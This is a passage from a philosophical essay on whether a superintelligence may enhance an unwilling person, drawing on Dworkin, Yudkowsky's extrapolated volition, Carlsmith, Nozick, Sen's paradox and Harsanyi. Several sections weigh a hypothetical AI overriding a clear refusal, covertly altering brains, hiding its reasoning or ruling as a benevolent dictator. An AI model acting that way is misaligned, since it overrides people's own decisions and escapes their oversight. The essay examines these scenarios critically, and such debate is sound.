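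### Consent that nobody gave

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a well-known objection to arguments from what people would have agreed to. He wrote that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose a man would have sold his painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value. Nobody may force him to sell it at that price on Wednesday, after he has learned what it is worth.

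Dworkin's seller would have agreed out of ignorance, whereas Ruth would agree because she knew more. But the objection still holds if we reverse the example. Suppose a man refuses to sell a painting because he wrongly thinks his grandmother painted it. A dealer who knows the truth still has no right to take the painting, even if he leaves a fair payment.

Hypothetical consent does seem to matter in an emergency. Doctors operate on an unconscious patient partly because she would agree if she could. They have to guess her answer because they can't ask her, whereas Ruth is awake and has given her answer. Even when a patient is unconscious, a clear refusal made beforehand would normally stop the doctors.

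Yudkowsky can reply that the procedure is meant to work out how an AI should help, and that he never claimed to be obtaining consent. He says its output has no moral authority and he would have no duty to change his opinions to match it. This is a fair defence, but it means that treating Ruth against her will is still hard paternalism, which extrapolation doesn't justify by itself.

Even as an account of help, the proposal sets some limits. According to Arbital, giving vegetarians the pepperoni pizza they would enjoy most would be an unhelpful way to feed them, though a utilitarian who counted only pleasure might have to recommend it. The example shows that making Ruth happier is not the same as giving her what she would want on reflection. It doesn't show that an actual refusal should always be respected, because a vegetarian's principles would probably survive extrapolation.

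### Which informed self

Philosophers had already debated a similar idea about wellbeing. According to full-information accounts, what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed. In Peter Railton's version, it is what her fully informed self would want her actual self to want. In the mid-1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati each published a paper criticising such accounts, and their criticisms are directly relevant to Ruth's case.

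Sobel doubts that anyone could be informed in the way the accounts require. To compare two lives properly, a person would need to know what each is like from the inside, which she may not be able to learn from descriptions. But living one life changes how she would experience the other. Someone who has lived many lives can't know what it is like to be an Amish woman who has never heard of the alternatives. Making her forget each life before starting the next would solve this problem, but then she couldn't compare them. Likewise, if Ruth experienced enhanced life, she would no longer know ordinary life as she does now.

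Sobel also suggests that an ideally informed self might see her actual life as we see life after severe brain damage, and might think her actual self would be better off dead. Ruth originally refused because she didn't want to become someone who would find her life small, but on a full-information account, the superintelligence would consult that version of her.

One reply is that comparing two options doesn't require complete knowledge of every possible life. We often know enough about a friend to predict that she would hate a job she has never done. Yudkowsky likewise asks only for the features of the outcome that an AI could predict with confidence. This reply fits Ruth's belief about enhanced people's friendships well, since that is a factual mistake, but it fits her original refusal less well, because she had believed everything the superintelligence told her.

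Rosati asks why the informed self should have any authority over the actual self. To appreciate so much information, Ruth would need different abilities and sensitivities, and perhaps a different temperament, so she can reasonably ask why the informed self's wishes should settle what is good for her.

Yudkowsky has a partial answer, because he wants the extrapolation to start from each person's own idea of improvement. An AI has to begin with changes that Ruth already recognises as improvements, such as correcting her mistakes of fact, and build on the results, rather than begin with what she would count as wisdom if she were wiser. She would then have some reason to accept the resulting judgement.

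In her original case, however, this answer creates a problem for the proposal. Knowing more facts may not change Ruth's mind, so the superintelligence would have to make the simulated Ruth think faster and better to get a different answer. But greater intelligence is part of what she turned down. The superintelligence would be asking an enhanced Ruth whether to enhance the real one, which is much like counting the approval she might give after the change. If it made only the improvements she accepts, the simulated Ruth might well refuse too.

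Other critics doubt that the process would lead to one answer. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about a simulated grid, and it is hard to see how the hunter-gatherer's wishes would lead to the scientist's. The blog post *CEV* argues that people's ideals differ more than their everyday choices do, so agreement gets harder the further an AI extrapolates. It recommends finding what people agree on before extrapolating. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* objects that the proposal has no theory of what sort of thing can become wise.

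Yudkowsky partly accepts this. He says different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard, and that he wouldn't mind as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. That may be tolerable for organising a society, although the philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticises the whole search for one correct set of values. Ruth's case is more troubling if two equally careful superintelligences could extrapolate her wishes and reach opposite answers, because the choice of superintelligence would then decide whether she was treated.

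### Hanson's objection

Yudkowsky said in the discussion under his 2008 essay that he wrote about what a good future might contain partly to dispel the idea that he wanted to create a god to rule everyone. The economist Robin Hanson replied that the essay strengthened that image. Hanson also doubted that someone who could recreate a dangerous power from scratch was especially likely to use it well.

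Hanson is right about the second point, because skill at neuroscience is weak evidence of good judgement and an AI that could read minds would have better evidence. Another reader suggested that the rule was a compromise between safety and freedom, since an AI could prevent every bad choice but would leave people with no sense of choosing.

The charge about a ruling god is harder to assess because it combines two complaints. The first is that a superintelligence would give orders and demand obedience. Yudkowsky's proposals avoid this, since he wants an AI that helps without issuing commands. He also thinks the AI would harm people by arguing with them or showing them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. The second complaint is that a superintelligence would rule people at all, which Yudkowsky's AI would still do without giving orders. If it treated Ruth on the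 basis of an extrapolation and kept its reasoning to itself, she couldn't point out where it had misunderstood her. Savulescu's adviser would not have this fault, because it helps people deliberate and then leaves the decision to them.

Hanson's complaint may also be about who chooses the god's values. One commenter asked why anyone should guess what a friendly AI would decide if the answer to every disagreement was that the AI is wiser. The commenter thought that if Yudkowsky was instead testing his design against his own moral intuitions, other people had good reason to worry about those intuitions. Extrapolating everyone's wishes is meant to address this worry but doesn't remove it, since somebody still has to decide what counts as knowing more or thinking better, and Yudkowsky admits that the programmers' choices would make a huge difference.

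### Three Worlds Collide

Most arguments about Ruth put readers in the superintelligence's position, but Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) puts all of humanity in Ruth's. He wrote it partly to illustrate his views on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what makes them true.

A human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own conscious children and consider this central to morality. The humans are horrified and consider forcing them to stop. The Superhappies, who are far more advanced and do not suffer, see humans much as humans see the Babyeaters, because humans let their children feel pain. The Superhappies propose that all three species change. Humans would lose the capacity for pain, and Babyeaters would eat only infants that had not yet become conscious. Each species would also adopt some of the others' values, so humans would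 also want to eat such infants, and the Superhappies would take up art and humour.

The story has two endings. In the "Normal Ending", humanity accepts. In the "True Ending", the crew blow up the star of a human colony to cut the only route to Earth. The colony has fifteen billion people and less than four hours' warning, too little to evacuate even a tenth of its children. Below the fifth part, *Three Worlds Decide*, Yudkowsky promised to call the second ending the "True Ending" only if someone thought of it in the comments before he posted the first.

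Readers disagreed about the result. According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, one of the most common reactions was surprise that the "Normal Ending" seemed better. Some readers thought that losing pain and eating infants that had never been conscious mattered little compared with fifteen billion lives. Others thought that keeping human nature was worth almost any number of deaths. In *Three Worlds Collide Analysis*, a discussion of the story, one reader suggested that people today are closer to the Superhappies than to the story's future humans, whose customs are strange in other ways. These comments come from people who chose to read and discuss the story online, so they don't show how common each view would be among people in general.

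Hanson objected to using fiction in this way, arguing that readers are inconsistent, so a good writer can move their moral beliefs by choosing which dilemmas to present and in what order. Yudkowsky replied in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* that he had first set out his arguments explicitly, then made the Superhappies' case as strong as he could. He also thinks conveying an experience can be a valid moral argument, as *Uncle Tom's Cabin* was against slavery. One reader of that post said the story had moved him further towards the Superhappies, which is some evidence that Yudkowsky didn't rig it in favour of his own side.

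As a thought experiment, the story shows clearly how a well-meant intervention looks to those who receive it. The Superhappies are kind, honest about their plans and willing to change themselves, and many readers still find their offer frightening. Anyone who would force the Babyeaters to spare their children also has to explain why the Superhappies may not force humans to spare theirs from pain. One answer is that the Babyeaters kill children who don't want to die, while an adult who keeps her own capacity for pain harms nobody else. This answer defends Ruth's choice but not that of parents who would leave their children able to feel pain, which is why the Superhappies' argument about children is their best one.

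The Superhappies judge human life largely by their own values, whereas an AI that followed Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would go by what humans themselves would want if they knew more. A reader pointed out that removing pain from a human mind would disturb other things, such as guilt and restraint, and that each repair would need another, until the mind was more Superhappy than human. He thought people would keep more of themselves if they controlled the changes.

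Nobody in the story asks individuals what they want. In one ending the crew accept the aliens' offer on behalf of everyone, and in the other they kill billions of people who might have preferred it. In the comments on *Three Worlds Decide*, one reader asked why a species should make such decisions when individuals could. Another proposed that the Superhappies switch off pain by default but let people switch it back on, which would spare children who had not yet decided that pain was worth having.

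## The case for letting enhanced and unenhanced people live side by side

Advocates of coexistence want terms that both enhanced and unenhanced people can live with, much like the reader who wanted the Superhappies to let people switch pain back on. They argue that peace requires respecting Ruth's refusal, so they don't have to show that she owns herself or that staying unenhanced would be good for her. A posthuman may think she is making a terrible mistake and still agree to leave her alone, as long as she leaves him alone too.

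### Preferences about other people's lives

Joe Carlsmith argues for this kind of tolerance in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024). Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips and kills everyone for their atoms. Carlsmith points out that a sufficiently powerful utilitarian would have a similar reason to kill everyone, since human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. An agent with better goals than Clippy's is therefore safe to live beside only if it also gives some weight to what others want, simply because they want it. Carlsmith thinks we should try to be the sort of agents that aliens wouldn't fear if they learned they were about to create us.

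Carlsmith imagines a liberal society with a sect whose members are kind and law-abiding, and who spend their spare money on paperclips, which they stack in their garages and back gardens. Their neighbours may think this a sad waste, but liberals would not normally see it as a reason to stop them. He calls the wish to stop them a "meddling preference", a preference about what someone else does within a space that is properly hers. The wish to enhance Ruth is also a meddling preference, because her brain is about as clearly her own space as anything could be.

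The sect then becomes cleverer and richer than everyone else without breaking any law. Other people keep very large private domains, but most of the reachable universe becomes paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he distinguishes it from killing people and taking their property, because the other people never owned the distant galaxies. Similarly, posthumans who settled every unclaimed star would have outcompeted the refusers, and Ruth could not use force to stop them. She could use force against posthumans who tried to rebuild her brain, because that would be an attack on her.

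Carlsmith's argument from peace is that the more differences in values people accept as grounds for force, the more they must either fight or become alike. Secure boundaries also save the resources that people would otherwise spend on conflict. But these benefits come mostly from agreements between parties of roughly equal power, and Ruth can't threaten a superintelligence. Carlsmith replies that before AIs become that powerful, there may be important stages when they and humans are matched closely enough to need each other's cooperation. They could agree on terms then. The refusers could no longer enforce the agreement later, so whether the stronger party kept it would depend on its ethics.

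AI may also make tolerance harder. Abolishing slavery and giving women equal rights made people both freer and better off, so reformers rarely had to choose between liberty and welfare. A superintelligence could raise people's welfare by reshaping their brains without making them freer. It would also give its controllers much more power over other people, without necessarily making those people better able to resist interference.

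The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) is more hopeful. In *Liberal AI*, he proposes AI-powered "Choice Engines" that would help people overcome poor information and biases while leaving the choice to them. Such tools would not reconcile the two aims in Ruth's case, though, because she is already well informed.

### Where a person's space ends

Carlsmith admits that he has no settled account of when something becomes someone's own. He asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory, and whether a government may tax rich paperclip collectors to help people who want staples. Ruth's brain is clearly her own, but much of what keeps it alive is shared. If most of her town wants the treatment in the water supply, she can't claim the whole reservoir. She can reasonably ask for a separate pipe, but someone then has to decide who pays for it. Posthumans who surrounded the Sun with solar collectors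 could leave her garden dark without touching her or her land. Existing property law doesn't cover who owns sunlight on its way to Earth, because the question has never needed an answer.

It is also hard to say what people may do inside their own space. Parents are not allowed to abuse a child in their living room, and a state's borders don't always protect it when it commits atrocities against its own people. Carlsmith expects the same problem with digital minds, since someone with a home computer might be able to create one and torture it. In many of these cases, outsiders intervene because someone inside is violating someone else's boundaries.

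This helps to explain why Carlsmith treats two alien societies differently. Yudkowsky's Babyeaters kill conscious children who want to live, so humans have a reason to intervene. But suppose a human woke up among peaceful aliens who made only paperclips and neither suffered nor felt much happiness. Carlsmith thinks the human should mostly leave them alone, even if he could use their factories for something he valued more.

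Refusers fall between these two examples, because they suffer but accept their own suffering. Carlsmith says that preventing suffering can justify crossing a boundary. If that includes the grief and illness that Ruth has chosen to remain capable of, Pearce could agree to coexistence and treat her against her will the next day. Coexistence therefore needs a rule that a person's suffering gives nobody else a right to intervene if that person accepts it. The rule would not protect a refuser who stopped another adult from taking the treatment.

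Posthumans might come to regard ordinary human life as a form of abuse. Carlsmith concedes that liberalism is not fully neutral and has to draw on particular human values to determine what to forbid. Permanent rules would protect people who refuse enhancement from a change in posthuman opinion but, like the God Machine's fixed list, would also preserve any mistakes in the rules.

### Communities that people can leave

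Nozick's framework for utopia, in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, extends these boundaries from individuals to communities. He starts with a model in which you can create any world and its inhabitants by imagining them. The inhabitants have the same power, so anyone who would rather live elsewhere can imagine another world and move there. Unhappy servants, for example, would leave. A world is stable only if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world they would prefer.

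In the real world, Nozick wants people to be free to form and leave communities of any kind. A community may restrict its members in ways that a state may not restrict its citizens. Ruth could join a town that expelled anyone who accepted enhancement, while her brother joined one that required it. Nozick opposes what he calls imperialistic utopians, who would force everyone into a single pattern. He contrasts them with missionary utopians, who try to persuade everyone, and existential utopians, who only want their own pattern to survive somewhere. His framework allows persuasion but rules out enhancing people who have refused, whether openly or secretly.

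People must be able to leave their community in practice. A woman born in a settlement that refuses enhancement can't choose to move to an enhanced one if her elders have hidden from her that such places exist. She also needs transport, enough property to start again and a community willing to take her. Nozick recognised that communities might keep their members ignorant and that children make this problem harder. He gave a central authority the job of enforcing the right to leave.

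Nozick's model rules out imagining people whose description guarantees that they want to stay, but a superintelligence could produce such people by altering their motives. If everyone in an enhanced town is free to leave and nobody does, an outsider can't tell whether they stay because the town is a good place to live or because their wish to leave was removed. A right to leave therefore has to include some protection against changes to the motives that would lead people to use it.

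Unenhanced people can also change groups more easily than enhanced people can. Ruth can take the treatment later and move in with the posthumans, but an enhanced man who regrets his choice may be unable to get his old mind back. Coexistence gives him a real choice only if the treatment is reversible or if unenhanced communities will accept him as he is. Some may refuse because they do not want a neighbour who can predict everything they do.

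Nozick's model has another weakness in Ruth's case. People in it get good terms because others want their company or work and would otherwise lose them to a rival world. Posthumans might want nothing Ruth can offer, in which case they would happily let her leave, but no community would compete to have her. People who refuse enhancement therefore need resources of their own as well as permission to leave.

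### The cost of leaving refusers room

Our galaxy contains at least 100 billion stars. If refusers kept the Solar System and posthumans took everything else, the refusers would have one star in 100 billion. If instead 10 billion refusers each received a star, they would own a tenth of the galaxy. Carlsmith cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If they were all like ours, the shares would be as follows.

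| What refusers keep | Share of our galaxy | Share of all reachable stars |
|---|---|---|
| The Solar System | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 2 × 10²¹ |
| One star for each of 10 billion refusers | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 billion |

On a proportional view, the importance of a loss depends on what share of the possible good people give up. Leaving the Solar System to those who refuse enhancement would then sacrifice almost nothing, and even giving each of them a star would be a trivial loss if humanity can reach other galaxies. Breaking the peace over so little would seem petty.

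A total utilitarian counts the potential lives lost by leaving the Solar System to people who refuse enhancement. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* estimated that every century of delay in colonising the local supercluster, which he took to contain about 10¹³ stars, loses some 10³⁸ potential human lives, most of them digital people running on computers powered by starlight. That is about 10²⁵ lives per star per century. Perhaps 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so leaving refusers the Solar System would lose a hundred trillion times that number every century. With 10 billion refusers, that is 10¹⁵ lives per refuser per century.

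Giving the refusers a smaller share doesn't change the conclusion if every possible happy life adds to the total, because any territory large enough to live in could support too many lives to ignore. Suppose they kept only Earth and the sunlight that falls on it, about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. At Bostrom's rate, that light could still support about 5 × 10¹⁵ lives a century, or 50,000 times as many people as have ever lived.

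The result depends heavily on including digital people. Bostrom's more conservative estimate, for biological humans, works out at about 10 billion per star. By that standard, ten billion refusers would fill the Solar System, so leaving it to them would not reduce the number of people who could live there. The only loss would be whatever extra happiness enhanced residents would have had. Giving every refuser a star would still mean far fewer lives, because each star could support 10 billion people instead of one.

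These numbers are also a problem for moderate side constraints. Many people think a constraint holds only until the stakes are high enough, as when breaking it would save a million lives. Carlsmith notes that the value of converting people's resources could quickly exceed any such threshold. Someone who would never let the superintelligence seize Ruth's home for the sake of a thousand strangers might have to allow it for 10¹⁵. A defender of the constraint could answer that saving people who exist is different from creating new ones. If the superintelligence leaves the Solar System alone, the extra digital people never exist, so they don't lose their lives.

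*Astronomical Waste* offers a total utilitarian some reason to be patient. Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The same reasoning applies to territory. Suppose only our galaxy is at stake and seizing the Solar System by force might start a war that destroys everything. If the seizure raises that risk by more than 1 in 100 billion, the expected loss exceeds the gain, and even a superintelligence would struggle to rule out so small an increase.

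But this argument can also work against the refusers. If leaving them alone created a greater than 1 in 100 billion chance that some future refuser would build a weapon that destroyed the galaxy, the same calculation would favour removing them. Nobody can estimate either probability to eleven decimal places, so a total utilitarian's respect for the boundary would rest on a guess.

Trade could make coexistence less wasteful. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democratic government can manage even a civilisation spread across many planets. They think clear property rights in medium-sized portions work better than common ownership or very fragmented shares. A refuser who owned a star would have little use for most of its energy and could lease it to posthumans. The refusers' tenth of the galaxy would then hardly be wasted.

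### Whether refusers could keep their share

Unenhanced people could lose that share through the same markets. Some writers worry that whoever first claims resources in space will hold them forever. Goldstein and Salib reply that trade moves resources to the people who value them most, whoever had them first, and point out that neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. This reply is more reassuring about posthuman monopolies than about the fate of people who refuse enhancement, because posthumans could almost always outbid them for land.

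Suppose refusers start with half of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 2 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 20 per cent. After fifty years, the refusers are 2.7 times as rich as they were, but they own only about 0.03 per cent of the total. This does them no harm if they own their land and can grow their own food. If they rent, or pay a tax based on what posthumans would pay for the land, they may have to leave. One remedy is a trust that can never sell the land. Economists would call that inefficient, but refusers want room to live in a way that is inefficient by posthuman standards.

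Carlsmith examines competition between whole value systems in a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. A hopeful assumption in this debate is that people with good values can copy their rivals' strategies. Someone who wants a happy universe can gather resources as ruthlessly as someone who wants paperclips, then use them differently at the end. But people who refuse enhancement can't copy one important strategy of their rivals, which is enhancement itself.

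People who refuse enhancement could employ AIs to compete for them, much as a parent who can't fight well might hire a guard to protect her children. Carlsmith thinks something like this might keep human values influential even when human labour is worthless. But he also lists the need to protect "frail biological humans" as a possible weakness. The refusers' AIs would have to spend part of their earnings on air, food and medicine for them, while rival AIs could spend everything on growth.

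The most dangerous rivals would be those that value growth for its own sake, which Carlsmith compares to locusts. If burning an entire galaxy let a fleet reach the next one 1 per cent faster, two fleets that both wanted to make something with the galaxies would gain by agreeing not to burn them. A locust would have no reason to agree, because it wants only to burn them and move on. Refusers could offer it nothing in exchange for the Solar System. They might be safe if defending a star takes far fewer resources than attacking one. Some of Carlsmith's acquaintances confidently expect this, but he doesn't share their confidence.

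Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require much restraint on competition, at least to stop such value systems from arising or growing strong. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. The controls could lead to totalitarian rule or end learning and experiment. He also thinks a locust world might be less bleak than it sounds, since its inhabitants would need to be intelligent and might well be conscious. Refusers would probably not be among those inhabitants, so this would be little comfort to them.

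### Who keeps the peace

If posthumans could remove the refusers whenever they liked, only something at least as powerful could stop them. A superintelligence could guard the Solar System and otherwise stay out of people's lives. This would protect Ruth from everyone except the superintelligence itself. Sparrow's point about the slave with a kind master applies, because she would keep her way of life only as long as the superintelligence was willing to protect it. It would also have to look inside communities to check that nobody was being held against their will or building a dangerous rival.

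The computer scientist Boaz Barak rejects arrangements that leave one entity in charge. In *All Watched Over* (2026), he discusses a very tentative suggestion by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Barak likens this to a parent looking after children, and considers it close to a benevolent dictatorship. People who refuse enhancement would have particular reason to worry, since an AI that disapproved of their choice could reduce their income without physically interfering with them.

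Barak wants no government, company or AI to have a monopoly on intelligence. He argues that the United States has lasted because of its checks and balances, not the virtue of its presidents, and that a model's good character can't replace democratic government. He works on AI safety and accepts that the risks are real, but he warns that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away people's freedom. His essay doesn't mention enhancement, but its closing hope that people will be free to pursue happiness "in the way we define it" would clearly include Ruth.

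If power were divided among many AIs, no single guard could betray the refusers, but the refusers would need allies. Suppose 10 billion refusers share a democracy with 10 billion posthumans who can copy themselves. After ten doublings there are more than 10 trillion posthumans, and refusers have about 0.1 per cent of the vote. Goldstein and Salib recognise a similar danger with AI voters, who might reproduce so easily that they break the system. They picture a federation of self-governing planets whose widest level of government imposes only the basic rules needed for peace. Refusers would want those rules to include their right to remain unenhanced, so that an ordinary majority could not remove it.

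Defensive technology could make unenhanced people less dependent on a guard or an electoral alliance. Good encryption keeps a message private whoever wins the next election, and a device that detected any tampering with Ruth's brain would make covert treatment much harder. A superintelligence might still defeat such a device, so it would be more useful against ordinary posthumans, or where rival AIs could check one another's work.

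AI developers have written rules about respecting people's choices. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that when someone wants help with a legal activity that would endanger only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy over their welfare. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the assistant to point out when a request seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, then respect the user's decision. Neither document deals with human enhancement. Applied to Ruth, both would favour an AI that made its offer, explained its concerns and accepted her answer. But they mainly cover how an assistant should treat the people it helps, so they leave open what it should do for Ruth when another person's AI is buying up the land around her.

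## Whether gains to others can outweigh one person's refusal

A superintelligence that looks after many people can't always respect each person's choices and also give them the results they all prefer. The economist Amartya Sen identified this problem in 1970. It arises even without comparing one person's wellbeing with another's, so we can examine it before asking whether the total gain to Ruth's neighbours exceeds her loss.

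### Sen's theorem

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, considered methods for turning individuals' rankings of outcomes into a group ranking. He proved that no such method can always identify a best outcome and also meet these three conditions.

1. Unrestricted domain (U): the method works whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. The Pareto principle (P): if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the group ranks it higher.
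3. Minimal liberalism (L): at least two people each have some private matter, such as the colour of their own walls, on which the group ranks the outcomes as that person does.

Suppose there is one dose of the treatment, and only Ruth and her neighbour Omar could take it. The possible outcomes are that nobody is enhanced (N), only Ruth is (R), or only Omar is (O). Ruth prefers N to R and R to O, because she wants nobody to take the dose but would rather take it herself than live next to an enhanced Omar. Omar prefers R to O and O to N, because he thinks Ruth would make better use of the dose but would rather take it himself than waste it.

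N and R differ only in what happens to Ruth's brain, so L ranks N above R, as she prefers. O and N differ only in what happens to Omar's brain, so L ranks O above N, as he prefers. Both prefer R to O, so P ranks R above O. These rankings form a cycle, so every outcome ranks below another.

| Outcome | Ranks below | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| N (neither enhanced) | O | Omar decides about his own brain |
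| R (only Ruth) | N | Ruth decides about her own brain |
| O (only Omar) | R | Both prefer R |

Sen's example has the same structure. As Econlib retells it, Mr Prude and Mr Lewd must decide which of them, if either, will read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it, and Lewd most wants Prude to have to read it.

If the superintelligence lets Ruth and Omar decide for themselves, she declines enhancement, he accepts it, and the result is O. Both would have preferred R, which the superintelligence could have brought about by treating Ruth against her will. Greater intelligence would not resolve the conflict, because the three conditions are logically incompatible.

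### What each reply gives up

One way out is to restrict U. The cycle depends on what Sen called nosiness, meaning preferences about other people's private choices. Carlsmith's "meddling preferences" are much the same. If Ruth cared only about her own brain, she would like O as much as N and prefer both to R. She and Omar would then no longer agree that R is better than O, and the cycle would disappear. Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend on people respecting one another's choices more than on any rule for collective decisions. But a superintelligence has to deal with people as they are, and many would have strong views about whether their neighbours should be enhanced.

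Restricting U looks even less promising for republican freedom, which Sparrow's slave lacks even if his master is kind. Christian List argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that this kind of freedom leads to a version of Sen's paradox, and that restricting U is not an easily available way out. This is to be expected, because Ruth is still at her neighbours' mercy if her liberty lasts only as long as they aren't nosy.

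Other replies weaken L. The early critics Hillinger and Lapham denied any general presumption in favour of individual choice when a choice affects other people's welfare. Sen (1971) replied that their liberalism would protect a person's freedom "only so long as nobody else objects to that action", and so would require nothing beyond the Pareto principle. Ruth needs a right to refuse because someone may object to her refusal.

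Donald Saari and Anne Petron propose a less drastic change, under which a person decides only if her choice doesn't impose "strong negative externalities" on others. They interpret Sen's cycles as showing when people's choices cause difficulties for others. In the example, choosing N over R moves Omar from his first choice to his last, and choosing O over N does the same to Ruth. If effects like these are strong enough, neither of them gets to decide. This rule is sensible for pollution, but Omar's only injury is that he dislikes what Ruth does with her own brain. A right with this exception would protect refusers least when they were most unpopular.

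The philosopher Allan Gibbard kept L but allowed people to waive their rights. If Ruth insists on N over R, Omar takes the dose and she ends up with O, her last choice. She would do better to waive her right and take the dose herself. They could sign a contract under which he declines the dose and she accepts it. But once he has declined, she would again prefer that nobody took it, and enforcing the contract would mean enhancing her against her present refusal. If the superintelligence only infers that she would waive her right, it relies on hypothetical consent, which was already a weak basis for overriding her.

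Sen concluded that people with liberal values may have to limit P, so that a unanimous preference would not always decide the matter, particularly when it concerns someone's private choice. The superintelligence could then leave Ruth and Omar with O even though both prefer R. This is uncomfortable because neither of them benefits by their own rankings, but each has decided what happens to his or her own brain.

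Nozick reaches the same outcome by keeping rights out of the ranking altogether. In a passage that the economist Mezzetti quotes, he says that rights "do not determine a social ordering" but set the limits within which a group may choose. Ruth's decision rules out R and Omar's decision to take the dose rules out N, so only O remains and there is nothing to rank. The Pareto principle can still guide choices among the options that rights leave open, but it can't bring back one that they have excluded.

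This avoids the cycle, although both of them still prefer R to what they get. Economists who later modelled rights as the moves available to players in a game found several variants of Sen's result, so even when rights are described differently, respecting them can leave people with an outcome they all like less. Nozick's account still gives the superintelligence a usable instruction. It should first rule out every option that involves altering someone who has refused, then choose the best of those that remain.

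### Why add wellbeing at all?

Unanimous preferences like the one for R over O are unusual. Usually, treating Ruth would benefit others but harm her, as in the earlier case where she loses 10 units and twenty strangers each gain 1. Utilitarians would approve of the treatment, but they need a reason for adding up different people's gains and losses.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known reason in 1955. He made three assumptions.

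1. Each person's preferences between risky prospects are consistent in the sense of expected utility theory. We can then give each outcome a number, called its utility for her, such that she always prefers the prospect with the higher average utility, weighted by probability.
2. The group's preferences, which represent what is better overall, are consistent in the same sense.
3. The Pareto principle applies to risky prospects. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group, and if everyone prefers one of them, the group does too.

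It follows that the value of an outcome for the group is a weighted sum of its utilities for individuals.

A coin toss shows why. Outcome A gives Ruth a utility of 10 and Omar 0, B gives Ruth 0 and Omar 10, and C gives them 5 each. A toss between A and B gives each of them an average of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and C, and by the third assumption the group is too. By the second assumption, the toss is worth the average of A and B to the group, so C must be worth that average too, with no bonus for equality. Extending this reasoning to every combination of utilities leaves only a weighted sum.

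The theorem is impressive because its assumptions don't mention adding utilities, but it supports less than utilitarians need. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that it leaves the weights undetermined. If Ruth's utility had a weight of 3 and each stranger's had a weight of 1, treating her would produce a weighted loss of 30 and a weighted gain of 20. Equal weights mean little until we can measure different people's utilities on a common scale. Sen also objected that Harsanyi's numbers describe how people choose under risk and needn't measure how well their lives go.

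Each assumption about the group can also be challenged. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second. Suppose only one person can have a benefit, and it would be equally good for Ruth or Omar to have it. Tossing a coin seems better than giving it to Ruth, because the toss gives Omar a fair chance, but Harsanyi's assumptions imply that the toss is no better. The third assumption extends the Pareto principle, and Sen's theorem gives defenders of liberty a reason to limit that principle. Someone who has already limited it to protect Ruth's refusal can consistently reject Harsanyi's conclusion too.

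### The separateness of persons

Nozick's example of the dentist was a version of an objection John Rawls had made in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls thought that utilitarians wrongly treated a society like a single person, as though an impartial spectator had absorbed everyone's desires into one mind. He concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

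This objection defeats the analogy, but Harsanyi's argument doesn't use that analogy. He treats people as separate, each with their own utilities, so a critic has to say which assumption fails to account for their separateness. The third is the best candidate. Before the coin toss, Ruth and Omar have equal prospects. Afterwards one has 10 and the other has nothing, and the loser has a complaint that nobody would have had under C. A critic who takes such complaints seriously can deny that the group should be indifferent between C and the toss.

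Utilitarians can also reply that the people who would benefit are separate persons too. Suppose Ruth refuses enhancement, but if enhanced she would discover a medicine that saves twenty strangers. If she stays as she is, each of the twenty dies and can't be compensated. The separateness of persons explains why saving them wouldn't make up for what Ruth loses if she is enhanced against her will, but not why her claim should defeat theirs.

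A defender of Ruth therefore needs another premise. Under Nozick's side constraints, altering her is morally different from failing to save the strangers. Rawls ranks basic liberties, including the integrity of the person, above social and economic advantages. His theory would forbid enhancing Ruth to make everyone richer, but the dying strangers are a harder case, because people need to be alive to use their liberties.

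### Limits on adding small benefits

Many people think that twenty lives might outweigh Ruth's refusal but no number of trivial pleasures could. T. M. Scanlon tried to explain this kind of judgement in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He considers each person's objection to a principle separately, so many people's small complaints can't add up to a large one.

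In Scanlon's main example, equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him severe electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer's disappointment would be nearly as bad as his pain.

The same method favours Ruth over the twenty strangers, because she would lose 10 units from the treatment and each of them would lose only 1 if she refused it. The result would be the same with twenty million strangers. But if even one stranger would die without the medicine that an enhanced Ruth would discover, his complaint may be stronger than hers. Limits on aggregation protect her much less in that case than they do against many small losses.

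Scanlon could reply that objections to a principle needn't be only about wellbeing. If anyone could alter a person's brain whenever this would save a life, nobody could count on keeping their own mind. Ruth could object to living under such a principle even if this particular treatment would cause her little harm. That objection is about control over her own brain, so it relies again on the right her defenders started with.

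A theory also has to handle harms that fall between the trivial and the largest one at stake. One proposal lets smaller harms add up against a larger one only if each is close enough to it in size. Suppose "close enough" means at least half as large, and consider three groups who need help.

- One person would lose 100 units.
- A thousand people would lose 60 each.
- A million people would lose 35 each.

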